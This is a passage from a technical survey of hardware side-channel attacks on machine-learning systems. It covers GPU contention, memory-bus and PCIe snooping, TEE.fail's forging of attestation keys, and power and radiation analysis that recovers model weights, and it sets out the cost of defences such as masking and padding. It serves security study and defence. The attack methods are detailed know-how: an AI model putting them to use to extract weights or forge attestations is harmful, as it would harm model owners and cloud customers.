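Song and colleagues also spied on language models that kept some of their data in host memory. The longer an answer was, the longer the delays lasted. When the researchers set the length of each answer, the attacker's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means all the answers are in the right order. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could stop on its own. The attack also has to separate one request from the next, which worked for six of nine fresh runs of the larger models and failed when requests were a second or less apart.

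Answer length can reveal whether a model refused a request, because refusals are often short. This attack worked best on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a balanced accuracy of 0.955 on 44 prompts. On the 14-billion-parameter version, two of three runs gave 0.65 and 0.82, and the third failed. The attack was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and could not work on Mistral-7B because that model answered forbidden prompts at full length.

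Song and colleagues found no useful leak in a more realistic server, which ran vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that moves the KV cache to host memory. They tried four ways of making it leak, but the attacker could not even tell whether the model was working. This is probably because the server writes to host memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them, but the leaking set-ups ran on different machines, so this explanation is uncertain. The attack is mainly a concern for people who run models too large for their GPU and constantly move data to and from host memory.

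### Prompt text and weights

Most of these attacks reveal which model is running, how much it reads and writes, or one fact about its behaviour. Recovering the words of a prompt requires a signal that depends on individual tokens, and the caches of an ordinary processor can provide one. A language model running on a personal computer shares those caches with other programs. For each token, the model reads one row of a large table, so an attacker who can tell which row entered the cache could in principle identify the token.

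Song and colleagues cite an attack that reads hardware caches during local inference. Fu and colleagues describe two other cache attacks. *GhostAccess* identifies the architecture and size of another customer's model. *MoEcho* uses processor caches and GPU performance counters to recover parts of prompts and responses from a mixture-of-experts model. This is possible because the tokens determine how much work each expert does.

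None of these attacks recovers a model's weights. A GPU normally takes the same time to multiply two numbers whatever their values, so contention reveals the amount and order of the work but very little about the weights. A covert channel could carry weights only if the sending program already had them. Even at the 70 kilobits per second reported in *NVBleed*, sending a 140 GB model would take about six months.

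### What the defences cost

Partitioning removes contention only in the parts it divides. *PAGE404* proposes giving each MIG partition its own migration counters and isolating its use of the driver, which would require changes by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software already gives each customer a separate driver, but it does not support Arm-based machines such as the GH200, and the delays might reappear in the host software that manages those drivers. *Spy in the GPU-box* suggests partitioning a resource only when monitoring detects contention, to limit the slowdown. That would be difficult under MIG because each partition has its own performance counters, so a monitor in one cannot detect an attacker in another.

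Operators can also change how the victim's work runs. Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule out of the model and into a separate program that checked each action afterwards. The attacker's classifier then did no better than guessing. However, the researchers supplied what each action was and whether the user had authorised it, which a real agent system would have to work out reliably for itself. Padding the work to hide its pattern is more general, but when Fu and colleagues replayed the model's activity on an FPGA, constant padding more than doubled the number of active cycles.

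Song and colleagues defended against the host-memory attack by making the victim always write to a 256 MiB region. This lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.96 to 0.47, but the researchers did not measure how much it would slow a real server. Placing customers on different memory controllers worked even better, cutting the victim's effect on the attacker's reads from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. This requires machines with more than one controller and makes customers harder to place.

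Zhang and colleagues suggest coarser timers, which would hinder some attacks far more than others. The host-memory attack can depend on differences of about 6 nanoseconds, so a less precise clock would force the attacker to collect many more measurements. Time slicing produces differences of milliseconds, which even a poor clock can measure. The delay-based attack in *PAGE404* counts how many reads the attacker can make before a page moves, so it needs a clock only to tell slow host memory from fast GPU memory. Developers also use precise timers to find out why their software is slow.

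Renting out whole GPUs stops attacks that depend on sharing a chip, but customers pay for any capacity they leave idle. It does not separate the host memory or the links between GPUs. A customer who also needs protection from leaks through either has to rent the entire server, including GPUs the workload may not need.

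## What can be learned from memory addresses and bus traffic?

The attacks in the last section measured traffic indirectly, through the delays it caused. Someone with a probe on the wires between an accelerator and its memory, or between a GPU and its host, can watch the traffic itself. Even when the processor encrypts the data, the addresses and commands stay readable, because a memory chip needs them to open the right row and to read or write. The observer can also count the bytes and note when they move.

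Memory addresses and bus traffic reveal a lot about a neural network, because it does much the same work on every run, and the amount of data each layer reads and writes depends on the layer's shape.

### A layer as a set of equations

Much of the early work attacked convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across its input. Suppose the input is $X$ values wide and high and has $C$ channels (a colour photograph has three). The layer has $K$ filters, each $R$ wide and high. If a filter moves $S$ positions at a time and the input has a border of $P$ zeros, the output's width is

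$$X' = \left\lfloor \frac{X - R + 2P}{S} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

The layer reads $X^2C$ input values and $R^2CK$ weights, and writes $X'^2K$ output values. An attacker who knows these three totals can search for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations.

The attacker first has to tell the weights, layer inputs and layer outputs apart. In *Reverse engineering convolutional neural networks through side-channel information leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) did this from the memory accesses alone. The accelerator only reads the weights. It writes one layer's output and then reads it back from the same addresses as the next layer's input, which marks the boundary between the layers.

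They tried the method on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its second layer takes an input of 27 × 27 values with 96 channels, and two designs fit the traffic equally well:

| | 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 64 filters of 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read | 5 × 5 × 96 × 256 = 614,400 | 10 × 10 × 96 × 64 = 614,400 |
| Values written | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |

The first design includes pooling, which shrinks the output by keeping one value from each small patch. Running time can rule out some designs, but here the second design needs only about 7% fewer multiplications than the first.

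Each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input, which rules out some combinations of designs. The second and third layers have two possible designs each, but each design for the third layer fits only one of the second layer's two possible outputs, so there are two combinations instead of four. Both give the fourth layer the same input, and only one design fits it. With two options for the first layer and six for the fifth, there are 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible networks.

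Hua and colleagues trained all 24 candidate designs. Their accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and several came within two percentage points of the best. A thief who wants a good design, but not necessarily the original, could keep the most accurate one. For SqueezeNet, a newer network with connections that skip layers, the equations left 329 combinations. Only nine remained if all the repeated modules had the same design, as they usually do in such networks.

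Weerasena and Mishra (2023) narrowed the possible architectures further by also using how some accelerators pass data between neighbouring arithmetic units. In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, they report recovering AlexNet's full structure.

### Ratios of weights from skipped zeros

Hua and colleagues could also learn something about the weights when an accelerator saved bandwidth by not writing zeros to memory. Many networks replace negative outputs with zero, so the number of writes then depends on the data.

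Suppose the attacker can choose the input, and sets one pixel to $x$ and the rest to zero. Where a weight $w$ meets that pixel, the output is $wx + b$, where $b$ is the filter's bias, a constant that the layer adds. The accelerator writes the result only if it is positive. The attacker varies $x$ until the write appears or disappears, at some value $x^*$. At that point $wx^* + b = 0$, so

$$\frac{w}{b} = -\frac{1}{x^*}.$$

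Repeating this for other weights gives the ratio of each weight to the bias. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes these ratios as remarkably precise, but the attacker still can't calculate the weights without knowing each filter's bias. The attack works on encrypted memory because it only requires observing the writes. It fails if the accelerator writes every zero, but this uses up the bandwidth that skipping zeros was meant to save.

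### Layer sequences from a GPU

The same job is harder on GPUs. Caches absorb many reads before they reach memory, and the software may run one convolutional layer as ten or more kernels, choosing among seven methods as it runs. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* with techniques from speech recognition. The attack is better known as DeepSniffer, from a 2020 version of the paper.

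A layer that is hard to recognise on its own is easier to identify from its neighbours, since designers tend to arrange layers in familiar orders, much as a speech recogniser can identify an unclear word from the words around it. Hu and colleagues described each kernel by six numbers, including its duration and how much it read and wrote. They trained a recogniser on thousands of randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known ones. Its errors, as a share of the true number of layers, ranged from 1.7% for VGG19 to 13.2% for the more complicated NASNet. Without context from neighbouring layers, about 30% of kernels were misidentified.

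DeepSniffer recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. Knowing the architecture still helped attackers subtly alter images to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. When they developed the altered images on a substitute model with the recovered architecture, 75.9% of the images fooled the victim model, compared with at most 25.5% when the attackers did not know the architecture.

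The assumed attacker has physical access to a device and sees only addresses on its memory bus, plus kernel events and transfer sizes on PCIe. Hu and colleagues took equivalent figures from NVIDIA's profiling software on a K40, a GPU from 2013, rather than probing a bus. A real probe would give noisier data, but the method still worked fairly well when they added noise. Random errors of 30% in the read and write volumes raised the error rate from about 8% to 16%.

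### Whole models from PCIe

The Hermes attack recovered every weight in a model because it read the data crossing the bus as well as the pattern of traffic. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that sells its model inside a device. The buyer can open the case and connect a PCIe analyser between the host and the GPU. On the hardware tested, weights and commands crossed that bus unencrypted.

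Interpreting the recording was the hard part. Processing one image produced millions of packets, often out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them were useful. NVIDIA did not document the command format. The traffic did not include layer types, but each type used its own kernels, and the kernels' code crossed the bus too. The researchers therefore ran known models first and built a database that matched kernels to layer types and recorded where the layer's dimensions appeared in each command.

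They then rebuilt three image classifiers on three consumer GPUs. Each reconstruction needed a recording of one image being processed and took between 5 and 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

The largest of these models had only 15 million weights. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a version of VGG16 that took up about 500 MB produced slightly more than that. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an analyser with a 64 GB buffer or recording a large model in several parts. The 140 GB language model from the first section would probably need both. The attacker also has to be recording when the weights load, but someone who owns the device can restart it at any time.

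The method does not depend on the model being small, so it should extend to language models, but this evidence does not show that it does. Jain and colleagues emulated the bus traffic in software when they tested their defence against Hermes, and the model they rebuilt was again a convolutional network.

### What GPU confidential computing changed

Confidential computing prevents the Hermes attack by encrypting PCIe traffic. Jain and colleagues cite an added delay of roughly 10% to 20%. They also note that the protection does not extend beyond NVIDIA's own links. Traffic between racks usually runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which confidential computing does not encrypt, and one unprotected machine is enough to expose the part of a model it handles.

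Customers also check a machine's attestation before they send it anything. An attacker who has a key that signs attestations can make an unprotected machine pass this check, and customers will then send it their weights and prompts.

### Reading repeated values in encrypted memory

Several attacks in 2025 targeted the host processor's memory. Intel (2025) says that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, a later attack from the WireTap team, extended WireTap's method to the newer DDR5 memory. It used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot that lets an attacker record the traffic.

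The recorded data is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again, the observer sees something like A, B, A. They can tell that the first and third values match, even though they cannot decrypt them. If they also know when the program writes a 0, they can work out that A stands for 0. Intel describes the result as a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext.

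Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used such a dictionary to steal an Intel attestation key. Each time the processor signs an attestation, it chooses a secret number $k$ and uses it in a long calculation. To save time, the software prepares a table of intermediate results and works through $k$ a few bits at a time, fetching one table entry for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry and matched it with what the software fetched, which gave them $k$. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the second half of a signature is

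$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n,$$

where $h$ is a hash of the message, $r$ is the first half of the signature, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the private key. Once $k$ is known, anyone can solve for $d$. A single signature was enough.

The stolen key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. The key let the researchers forge attestations for both SGX, Intel's technology for protecting part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor does not hide it from someone reading the memory bus.

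An earlier estimate put this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with less than $1,000 of second-hand parts, using only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. This is partly because the researchers could watch only one memory channel and had to steer the relevant data onto it. A dishonest operator usually controls the kernel anyway.

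A dictionary only works for values the attacker can anticipate. It would work poorly for reading a model's weights, because each 16-byte encrypted block holds eight FP16 weights and has too many possible values to list.

### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing without touching the GPU's memory. A customer who rents a protected GPU relies on two attestations, one from the processor covering the virtual machine and one from the GPU. The customer needs the processor's attestation to trust the software that presents the GPU's attestation.

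Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to forge the processor's attestation, and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both attestations passed the check, although the workload ran with no protection. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in protected virtual machines. One was a front end for a language model.

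The danger is greatest where strangers can supply the hardware. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so the operator may be the attacker. In a large cloud data centre, an attacker would need to get inside and work on the server. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Intel and AMD (2025) consider physical attacks out of scope.

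### Why HBM is harder to tap

Server memory comes in modules that plug into slots, so an attacker can fit an interposer between a module and its slot without damage. HBM has no slot, and microscopic lines on a shared piece of silicon connect each stack to the GPU instead. Each stack on an H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on a DDR5 module. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the HBM lines, which would probably destroy the chip.

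This also protects the address patterns that Hua and colleagues used. But the protection is only physical, because the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. It also does not cover weights the server keeps in host memory.

### Hiding the pattern, and its cost

The most thorough way to hide addresses is oblivious RAM, which Hu and colleagues mention as a subject for further work. It moves a block of data to a new random place every time a program uses it and hides each real access among decoys. A common design arranges memory as a tree and reads and rewrites a whole path for each access. With a billion blocks, a path has about 30 levels, so at four blocks per level, one read becomes roughly 240 transfers. Memory speed usually limits text generation, so a slowdown anywhere near this would make a chatbot unusable.

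Most language models don't need to hide the memory addresses of most of their data, because they read nearly all their weights in the same order whatever the prompt. One exception is the embedding table, which has a row for each token, so the address of a row reveals the token. Reading the entire table each time would hide which row was needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, that would add about 1 GB to the roughly 15 GB the model reads per token, or about 7%. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to protect, since each token determines which experts the GPU reads.

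Padding adds dummy traffic to hide the real traffic. The PCIe link is mostly idle after a model has loaded, and Jain and colleagues found that filling it with harmless transfers did not measurably slow the model. This should hinder someone copying GPU memory over the link, but it may be less effective against someone who only records the traffic, since Hermes already discarded 98% of what it captured. Dummy memory accesses slow the model more because they compete with it for bandwidth.

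Jain and colleagues also scattered the model's pages around GPU memory. Within about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a copy of the memory without this defence, but not even 64 MB with it. Shuffling the pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds. They call this negligible if it happens once every 1,000 iterations, though users would notice such a pause if an iteration means one token. The defence is suited to stopping an attacker who has a single copy of the memory. Someone watching the addresses live could probably recover the order of the pages from the order in which the GPU reads them.

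Another approach rewrites the network so that it produces a different trace but the same answers. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) presents an attack designed to undo the rewriting.

Encrypting a repeated value differently at each write would stop the dictionary attacks. The processor could do this by mixing in a counter that increases with every write, but it would have to store the counters and protect them from tampering. An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes would take up an eighth as much space as the data, and looking up counters would add memory traffic. Intel's older desktop version of SGX did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to support 1 TB on servers, and has indicated that a microcode update cannot restore it on current processors.

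## Can a model be read from a chip's power draw and radiation?

Encryption can protect weights in memory or on a bus, but not while the chip multiplies with them. Those multiplications draw power and give off radiation, and both vary slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker with a probe beside the chip can therefore recover weights that never cross a bus in readable form. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, cite one such attack on an AMD accelerator that keeps its weights inside an encrypted hardware design. (The same signals can expose a user's input, and on-chip sensors sometimes let software measure them.)

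### Why switching bits leaks

When a wire inside a chip changes from 0 to 1, the power supply charges it, and when it changes back, the charge drains away. A wire that keeps its value draws very little current, so the current in each clock cycle rises with the number of bits that change. A changing current also creates a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip or its power circuit can pick up.

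Attackers usually predict this leakage by counting bits. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) uses two such counts. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that differ between a register's old value and its new one. Overwriting 5 (0101) with 6 (0110) flips two bits, while overwriting 7 (0111) with 8 (1000) flips four. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in a single value, and it often fits the leakage from data crossing an internal bus. Both counts ignore everything else the chip is doing, but the attack only needs them to be right on average.

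An attacker can see a network's layers start and finish as bursts and pauses in one trace, a recording of the chip's power draw or radiation over time. A single weight changes the trace far too little to see, so recovering weights requires comparing many traces statistically.

### Guessing one weight at a time

The usual method is called correlation analysis, and researchers first used it to extract secret keys from devices such as smartcards. It works on neural networks because a chip can't calculate a large weighted sum in one step. It builds the sum up in a register:

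$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_jx_j,$$

where $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ is its weight and $s_j$ is the sum so far.

The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For every possible value of the first weight, $w_1$, they calculate what $s_1$ would have been for each input and how many bits of the register would have flipped. Each guess therefore gives a list of predicted bit flips. The attacker compares each list with the signal measured when the chip calculated $s_1$, and keeps the guess with the highest correlation. Once they know $w_1$, they also know $s_1$ for each input, and can move on to $w_2$ with the same traces.

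Suppose the register starts at zero and the true weight is 3. These are the numbers of bits that would flip for four inputs:

| Input | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 5 | If the weight is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A signal that is strongest for input 5 rules out a weight of 5. But it can't distinguish a weight of 3 from 6, because doubling the weight shifts the bits of each product one place to the left without changing the number of 1s. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) also found that attacking a filter's first weight alone was unreliable, and suggests guessing the first two together. It points out that software that converts weights to INT8 commonly scales them so that the largest is at the end of the range. This can help as well, because doubling that weight would put it out of range.

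Guessing one weight at a time makes the attack feasible. FP16 has 35,330 possible values between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie. A filter with nine weights has about 10<sup>41</sup> possible combinations, but an attacker who can determine each weight before moving to the next has to test only about 318,000 guesses.

### What noise costs

A standard formula estimates how many traces the attacker needs:

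$$n = 3 + 8\left(\frac{z}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the right guess's predictions and the measurements, and $z$ sets the required confidence. At $z = 3.719$, an unrelated wrong guess would show a higher correlation than the right one once in 10,000 times. A correlation of 0.1 then requires about 2,750 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 requires about 277,000. For small correlations the formula is close to $n = 28/r^2$, so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

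Real attacks often need more traces than this. With 35,330 candidates, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still leave three or four wrong guesses ahead of the right one on average. Raising $z$ to 5.2 would nearly eliminate them but double the number of traces needed. Wrong guesses that resemble the right one are even harder to exclude, because their predictions also correlate with the signal.

The type of chip strongly affects $r$. A simple processor executes one instruction at a time, so the targeted calculation accounts for much of the signal. On a GPU, hundreds or thousands of other threads contribute to the signal at the same time. GPU thread timing also varies between runs, so the attacker has to align the traces before comparing them.

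### Microcontrollers

Early attacks on neural networks targeted microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and sensors. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues measured an 8-bit AVR chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), retitled *CSI NN* in 2019. They counted the layers and neurons from the traces and identified each activation function, the step that follows the weighted sum, from how long it took. They used correlation analysis to estimate weights to within 0.01. The attacker needed to know some of the inputs and outputs, but not the architecture or the training data.

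A network rebuilt from weights recovered to a precision of 0.01 may still work almost as well as the original, whereas a secret key with one wrong bit is useless. Batina and colleagues note that even a failed attack on a weight can reveal something useful about its value.

They describe the attack as a full recovery on both chips, but *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists it as unsuccessful at extracting weights from the 32-bit chip and reports that it did not recover biases. The result for the 8-bit chip, which ran at 20 MHz, is therefore safer to rely on. Both chips have far less parallelism than an accelerator.

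### Layer settings from an Edge TPU

*TPUXtract* attacked the Edge TPU, a small Google chip that runs models on devices rather than in data centres. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and scanned the chip with a probe in a 10-by-10 grid. They left the probe where the signal at 500 MHz, the chip's operating frequency, was strongest.

*TPUXtract* aims to recover the settings of each layer, such as its type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function. It runs candidate configurations on the device itself, so it can recognise designs that no classifier has been trained on. For the first layer, it tries about 5,500 configurations, records one radiation trace of each and finds the one that best matches the victim's trace. It then keeps that layer fixed and tries every configuration of the second. It tests the layers in order because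 a layer's radiation also depends on the size of the input it receives from earlier layers.

Across 18 image models with between 28 and 242 layers, the attack recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings. The mistakes were small. In one model, it estimated 963 nodes for a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so a model with 63 layers would take about eight days and the largest model about a month.

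The attack does not recover weights, and the attacker must be able to load other models onto the device, which is easy on a development board but may be impossible on a finished product. The accuracy figure also assumes that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed into a layer that joins two branches of the network. Kurian and colleagues could identify the inputs to layers that add two branches by setting some of the victim's weights to zero, but an attacker would need another way of doing that on a real device. They found no such test for layers that concatenate two branches.

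Other attacks have recovered architectural information from different hardware. Maia, Xiao and colleagues measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined radiation with timing to tell networks apart. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues targeted the configuration of the accelerator itself on FPGAs in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025). Attackers usually need such information before they can extract the weights.

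### Weights from a small GPU

*BarraCUDA* was the first published attack to extract weights from a GPU through its physical signals, according to Horvath and colleagues. They targeted two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe between capacitors in the power circuit beside the chip.

Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and has an identical board to practice on. They used the practice board to find when each weight leaks. They recorded one set of traces with the weight fixed and another with it changing at random, then looked for moments when the two sets differed. The usual threshold in this test is a t-score of 4.5. They also had to disassemble NVIDIA's code to learn the order in which the GPU adds the products, because correlation analysis requires knowing the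 previous partial sum.

The target was a slightly modified version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | FP16 | INT8 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

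On the Jetson Nano, this is less than 0.2% of the model. Attacking more layers should not require more traces there, so the main obstacle is computing time. At six minutes per weight, the whole model would take about 60 years, but an attacker who split the work among many machines with 600 times the total computing power could finish in a little over a month. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or a state would have them. The traces would also need a lot of storage, since a single trace of the first layer contains 400,000 samples.

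The INT8 attack is harder to carry out beyond the first layer. One instruction on the Orin Nano multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all the products to the register, so the attacker would normally have to guess four weights at once, from about 4.3 billion combinations. In the first layer, the attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. Deeper layers receive their inputs from the layers before them, so the attacker would have to find images that happen to produce zeros in the right places. Horvath and colleagues describe ways to look for such images but do not show that these methods work.

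NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which is little help to a company that sells its model inside a device.

### A better model of the GPU

Large models rely mostly on Tensor Cores, units inside NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small matrices in one instruction. *BarraCUDA* did not attack them, but in *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues did, using a probe directly above the exposed chip of an Orin Nano. They used an infrared image of the silicon to find the compute units instead of searching the whole surface.

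A GPU runs threads in groups, which NVIDIA calls warps. The 32 threads of a warp normally execute the same instruction together. In the layer that *Kraken* attacked, one instruction multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once and so changed 16 registers. *BarraCUDA* would have predicted the leakage of one register and treated the other 15 as noise. *Kraken* predicts the total:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} HD(s_i, s_i'),$$

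where $HD$ is the Hamming distance between a register's old value $s_i$ and its new value $s_i'$. If the 16 contributions were independent and equally strong, this would make the correlation four times as high. By the formula above, the attacker would then need only a sixteenth of the traces.

*Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The attackers knew the architecture and chose mostly zero inputs, so that each result depended on a single weight. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. It compares this with "millions" for *BarraCUDA*, but that attack also needed only about 300,000 on average for INT8 weights on the same board. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is probably real, because Tensor Cores do more work in parallel and *Kraken* ran the chip at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

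*Kraken* also describes a higher-order attack, which combines the signal from several moments in one trace. It uses the fact that a filter slides across the image, so the same weight appears in many multiplications at different times. Horvath and colleagues added the measurements from two or three moments, squared the sum, and correlated it with the combined predictions. With three moments, the correct value for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

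### What the far-field test showed

All these attacks require a probe within millimetres of the chip or its power circuit. *Kraken* also tested whether weights leak at greater distances, known as the far field. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with just over one billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. They pointed an antenna at the GPU from 25 cm away, and then from 100 cm away behind glass. A software-defined radio recorded the signal around 2,565 MHz, the GPU's boost clock frequency.

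Each generated token was easy to see as a separate burst of activity, and larger batches (sets of prompts the GPU processes at once) visibly took longer. With 300,000 traces and batches of 32 or 128 copies of the same prompt, the leakage test also found that changing a single weight changed the signal.

Identifying a weight was much harder. One instruction on this GPU combines eight weights, and Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them. They then tested 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They recorded 2 million traces from 100 cm away, using 4,000 different inputs repeated 500 times each. They did this for one weight in each of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The correct candidate ranked first for the query weight, fifth for the key weight and 12th for the value weight.

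The test therefore identified one weight outright, given seven of its neighbours. For the other two, the right value ranked in the top 12 out of 5,106, which is still far better than chance. This is good evidence that the weights affect the radiation at this distance, although Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples, which may not be typical. The test did not extract a model, and they say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

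If the attacker didn't already know the other seven weights, they would also have to guess those weights' combined contribution, which raises the number of guesses to as many as 2<sup>44</sup>, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. They would also have to hold that contribution constant while varying the eighth input. A user can't do this by choosing prompts, because each token always enters the model as the same vector. Horvath and colleagues suggest that laser faults might achieve it, but using a laser requires close access to the chip.

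### Adapters as smaller targets

*Kraken* argues that an attacker may not need to extract the whole model. Many companies start from a language model with public weights and adapt it with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the adapted model uses $W + BA$. An attacker who can download $W$ needs to extract only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights, while $A$ and $B$, with a typical inner width of 8, together contain 32,768, less than 1% as many.

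The argument is convincing for computing time, since the attacker has to guess each weight separately, but less so for the number of traces, because one set of traces can serve for many weights. Companies also often add $BA$ to $W$ before they deploy the model, to avoid the extra multiplications. The GPU then never handles $A$ or $B$ separately, and every weight in the matrix may have changed slightly. In principle, eight rows and eight columns of the combined matrix would usually be enough to work out $BA$, but rounding errors could hide such small changes. Horvath and colleagues did not extract an adapter, either from close up or from a distance.

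### Splitting values into random shares

Correlation analysis depends on predicting what a register contains. Masking prevents that prediction by splitting each sensitive value into random parts, called shares. Before each run, the chip generates a random number $m$ and replaces the input $x$ with the two shares $x - m$ and $m$. The numbers wrap around at a fixed size, so each share on its own looks completely random.

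Additions and multiplications by a weight are easy to mask, because the chip can process the shares separately:

$$w(x - m) + wm = wx.$$

Nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, are harder to mask. Suppose $x$ is 5 and its shares are 12 and −7. Applying ReLU to each share gives 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 5. Whether $x$ is positive depends on both shares, but adding them to check would put the secret value back in a register. A masked chip has to compute the sign through many small logic operations on the shares, using fresh random bits along the way.

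*MaskedNet* (2019) measured the overhead of masking on an FPGA that ran a binarised network, in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Without protection, an attacker could recover the weights from 200 traces. The protected version took 2.8 times as long and used 2.3 times the chip area. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), it was designed to keep power consumption constant during the sign calculation instead of masking that step.

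*BoMaNet* (2020) went further and masked the whole network, using protected look-up tables for the nonlinear steps. It claims to be the first fully masked neural network accelerator, and recommends full masking for critical uses such as defence. It too was designed for binarised networks, whose arithmetic is much simpler than a language model's. These designs can't simply be added to existing GPUs and TPUs, because effective masking requires specially built logic gates, as *No TPU Left Behind* points out.

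### How higher-order attacks answer masking

Masking makes each share look random, but the shares are still related. Suppose the secret is a single bit, which the chip splits into two bits that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. If power rises with the number of ones, a secret of 0 produces a total of either 0 or 2, while a secret of 1 always produces 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so an attacker using ordinary correlation analysis finds nothing. But the spread differs, and an attacker can detect the difference by squaring each measurement's distance from the average. If the chip handles the shares at different times, the attacker first has to combine measurements from two points in the trace.

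Researchers originally developed higher-order attacks to defeat masking. *Kraken* used the idea to reduce the number of traces needed to attack unprotected chips, so its results don't show that anyone has broken masking on a GPU.

Combining shares also combines their noise. As a rough guide, if each share has a correlation of $r$ with the signal, the combination has a correlation of $r^2$ at best. An attack that needed 2,750 traces at $r = 0.1$ would then need about 277,000. At $r = 0.01$, the number would rise from 277,000 to nearly 2.8 billion. Masking is therefore most effective on a chip that is already noisy, so a GPU would be a good candidate if it had the necessary circuits.

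A third share would raise the number of traces again, to about 28 million in the first example. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* notes that *MaskedNet* could be extended this way. The computation required would grow quickly, because a nonlinear operation on two masked values generally has to combine every share of one with every share of the other.

### Hiding the signal

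Hiding leaves the values unchanged but weakens their effect on the trace. One approach replaces each wire with a pair, exactly one of which switches in each cycle, so power consumption stays nearly constant. This requires a custom chip or FPGA with roughly twice the circuitry. Adding noise is simpler but less effective. Doubling the noise roughly halves a small correlation, so the attacker needs four times as many traces, but someone who owns the device can keep recording them.

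Metal shielding should stop far-field attacks, according to *Kraken*. It does much less against someone who can open the case.

Batina and colleagues proposed shuffling, which changes the order of a neuron's multiplications in each run. With nine multiplications in random order, each has a one-in-nine chance of happening at a given moment. The correlation drops to about a ninth, and the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. The attacker can reduce this to about nine times as many by adding up the signal from all nine moments. Shuffling relies on the chip doing its multiplications one after another, which is why Kurian and colleagues, in *No TPU Left Behind*, consider it unsuitable for GPUs and TPUs.

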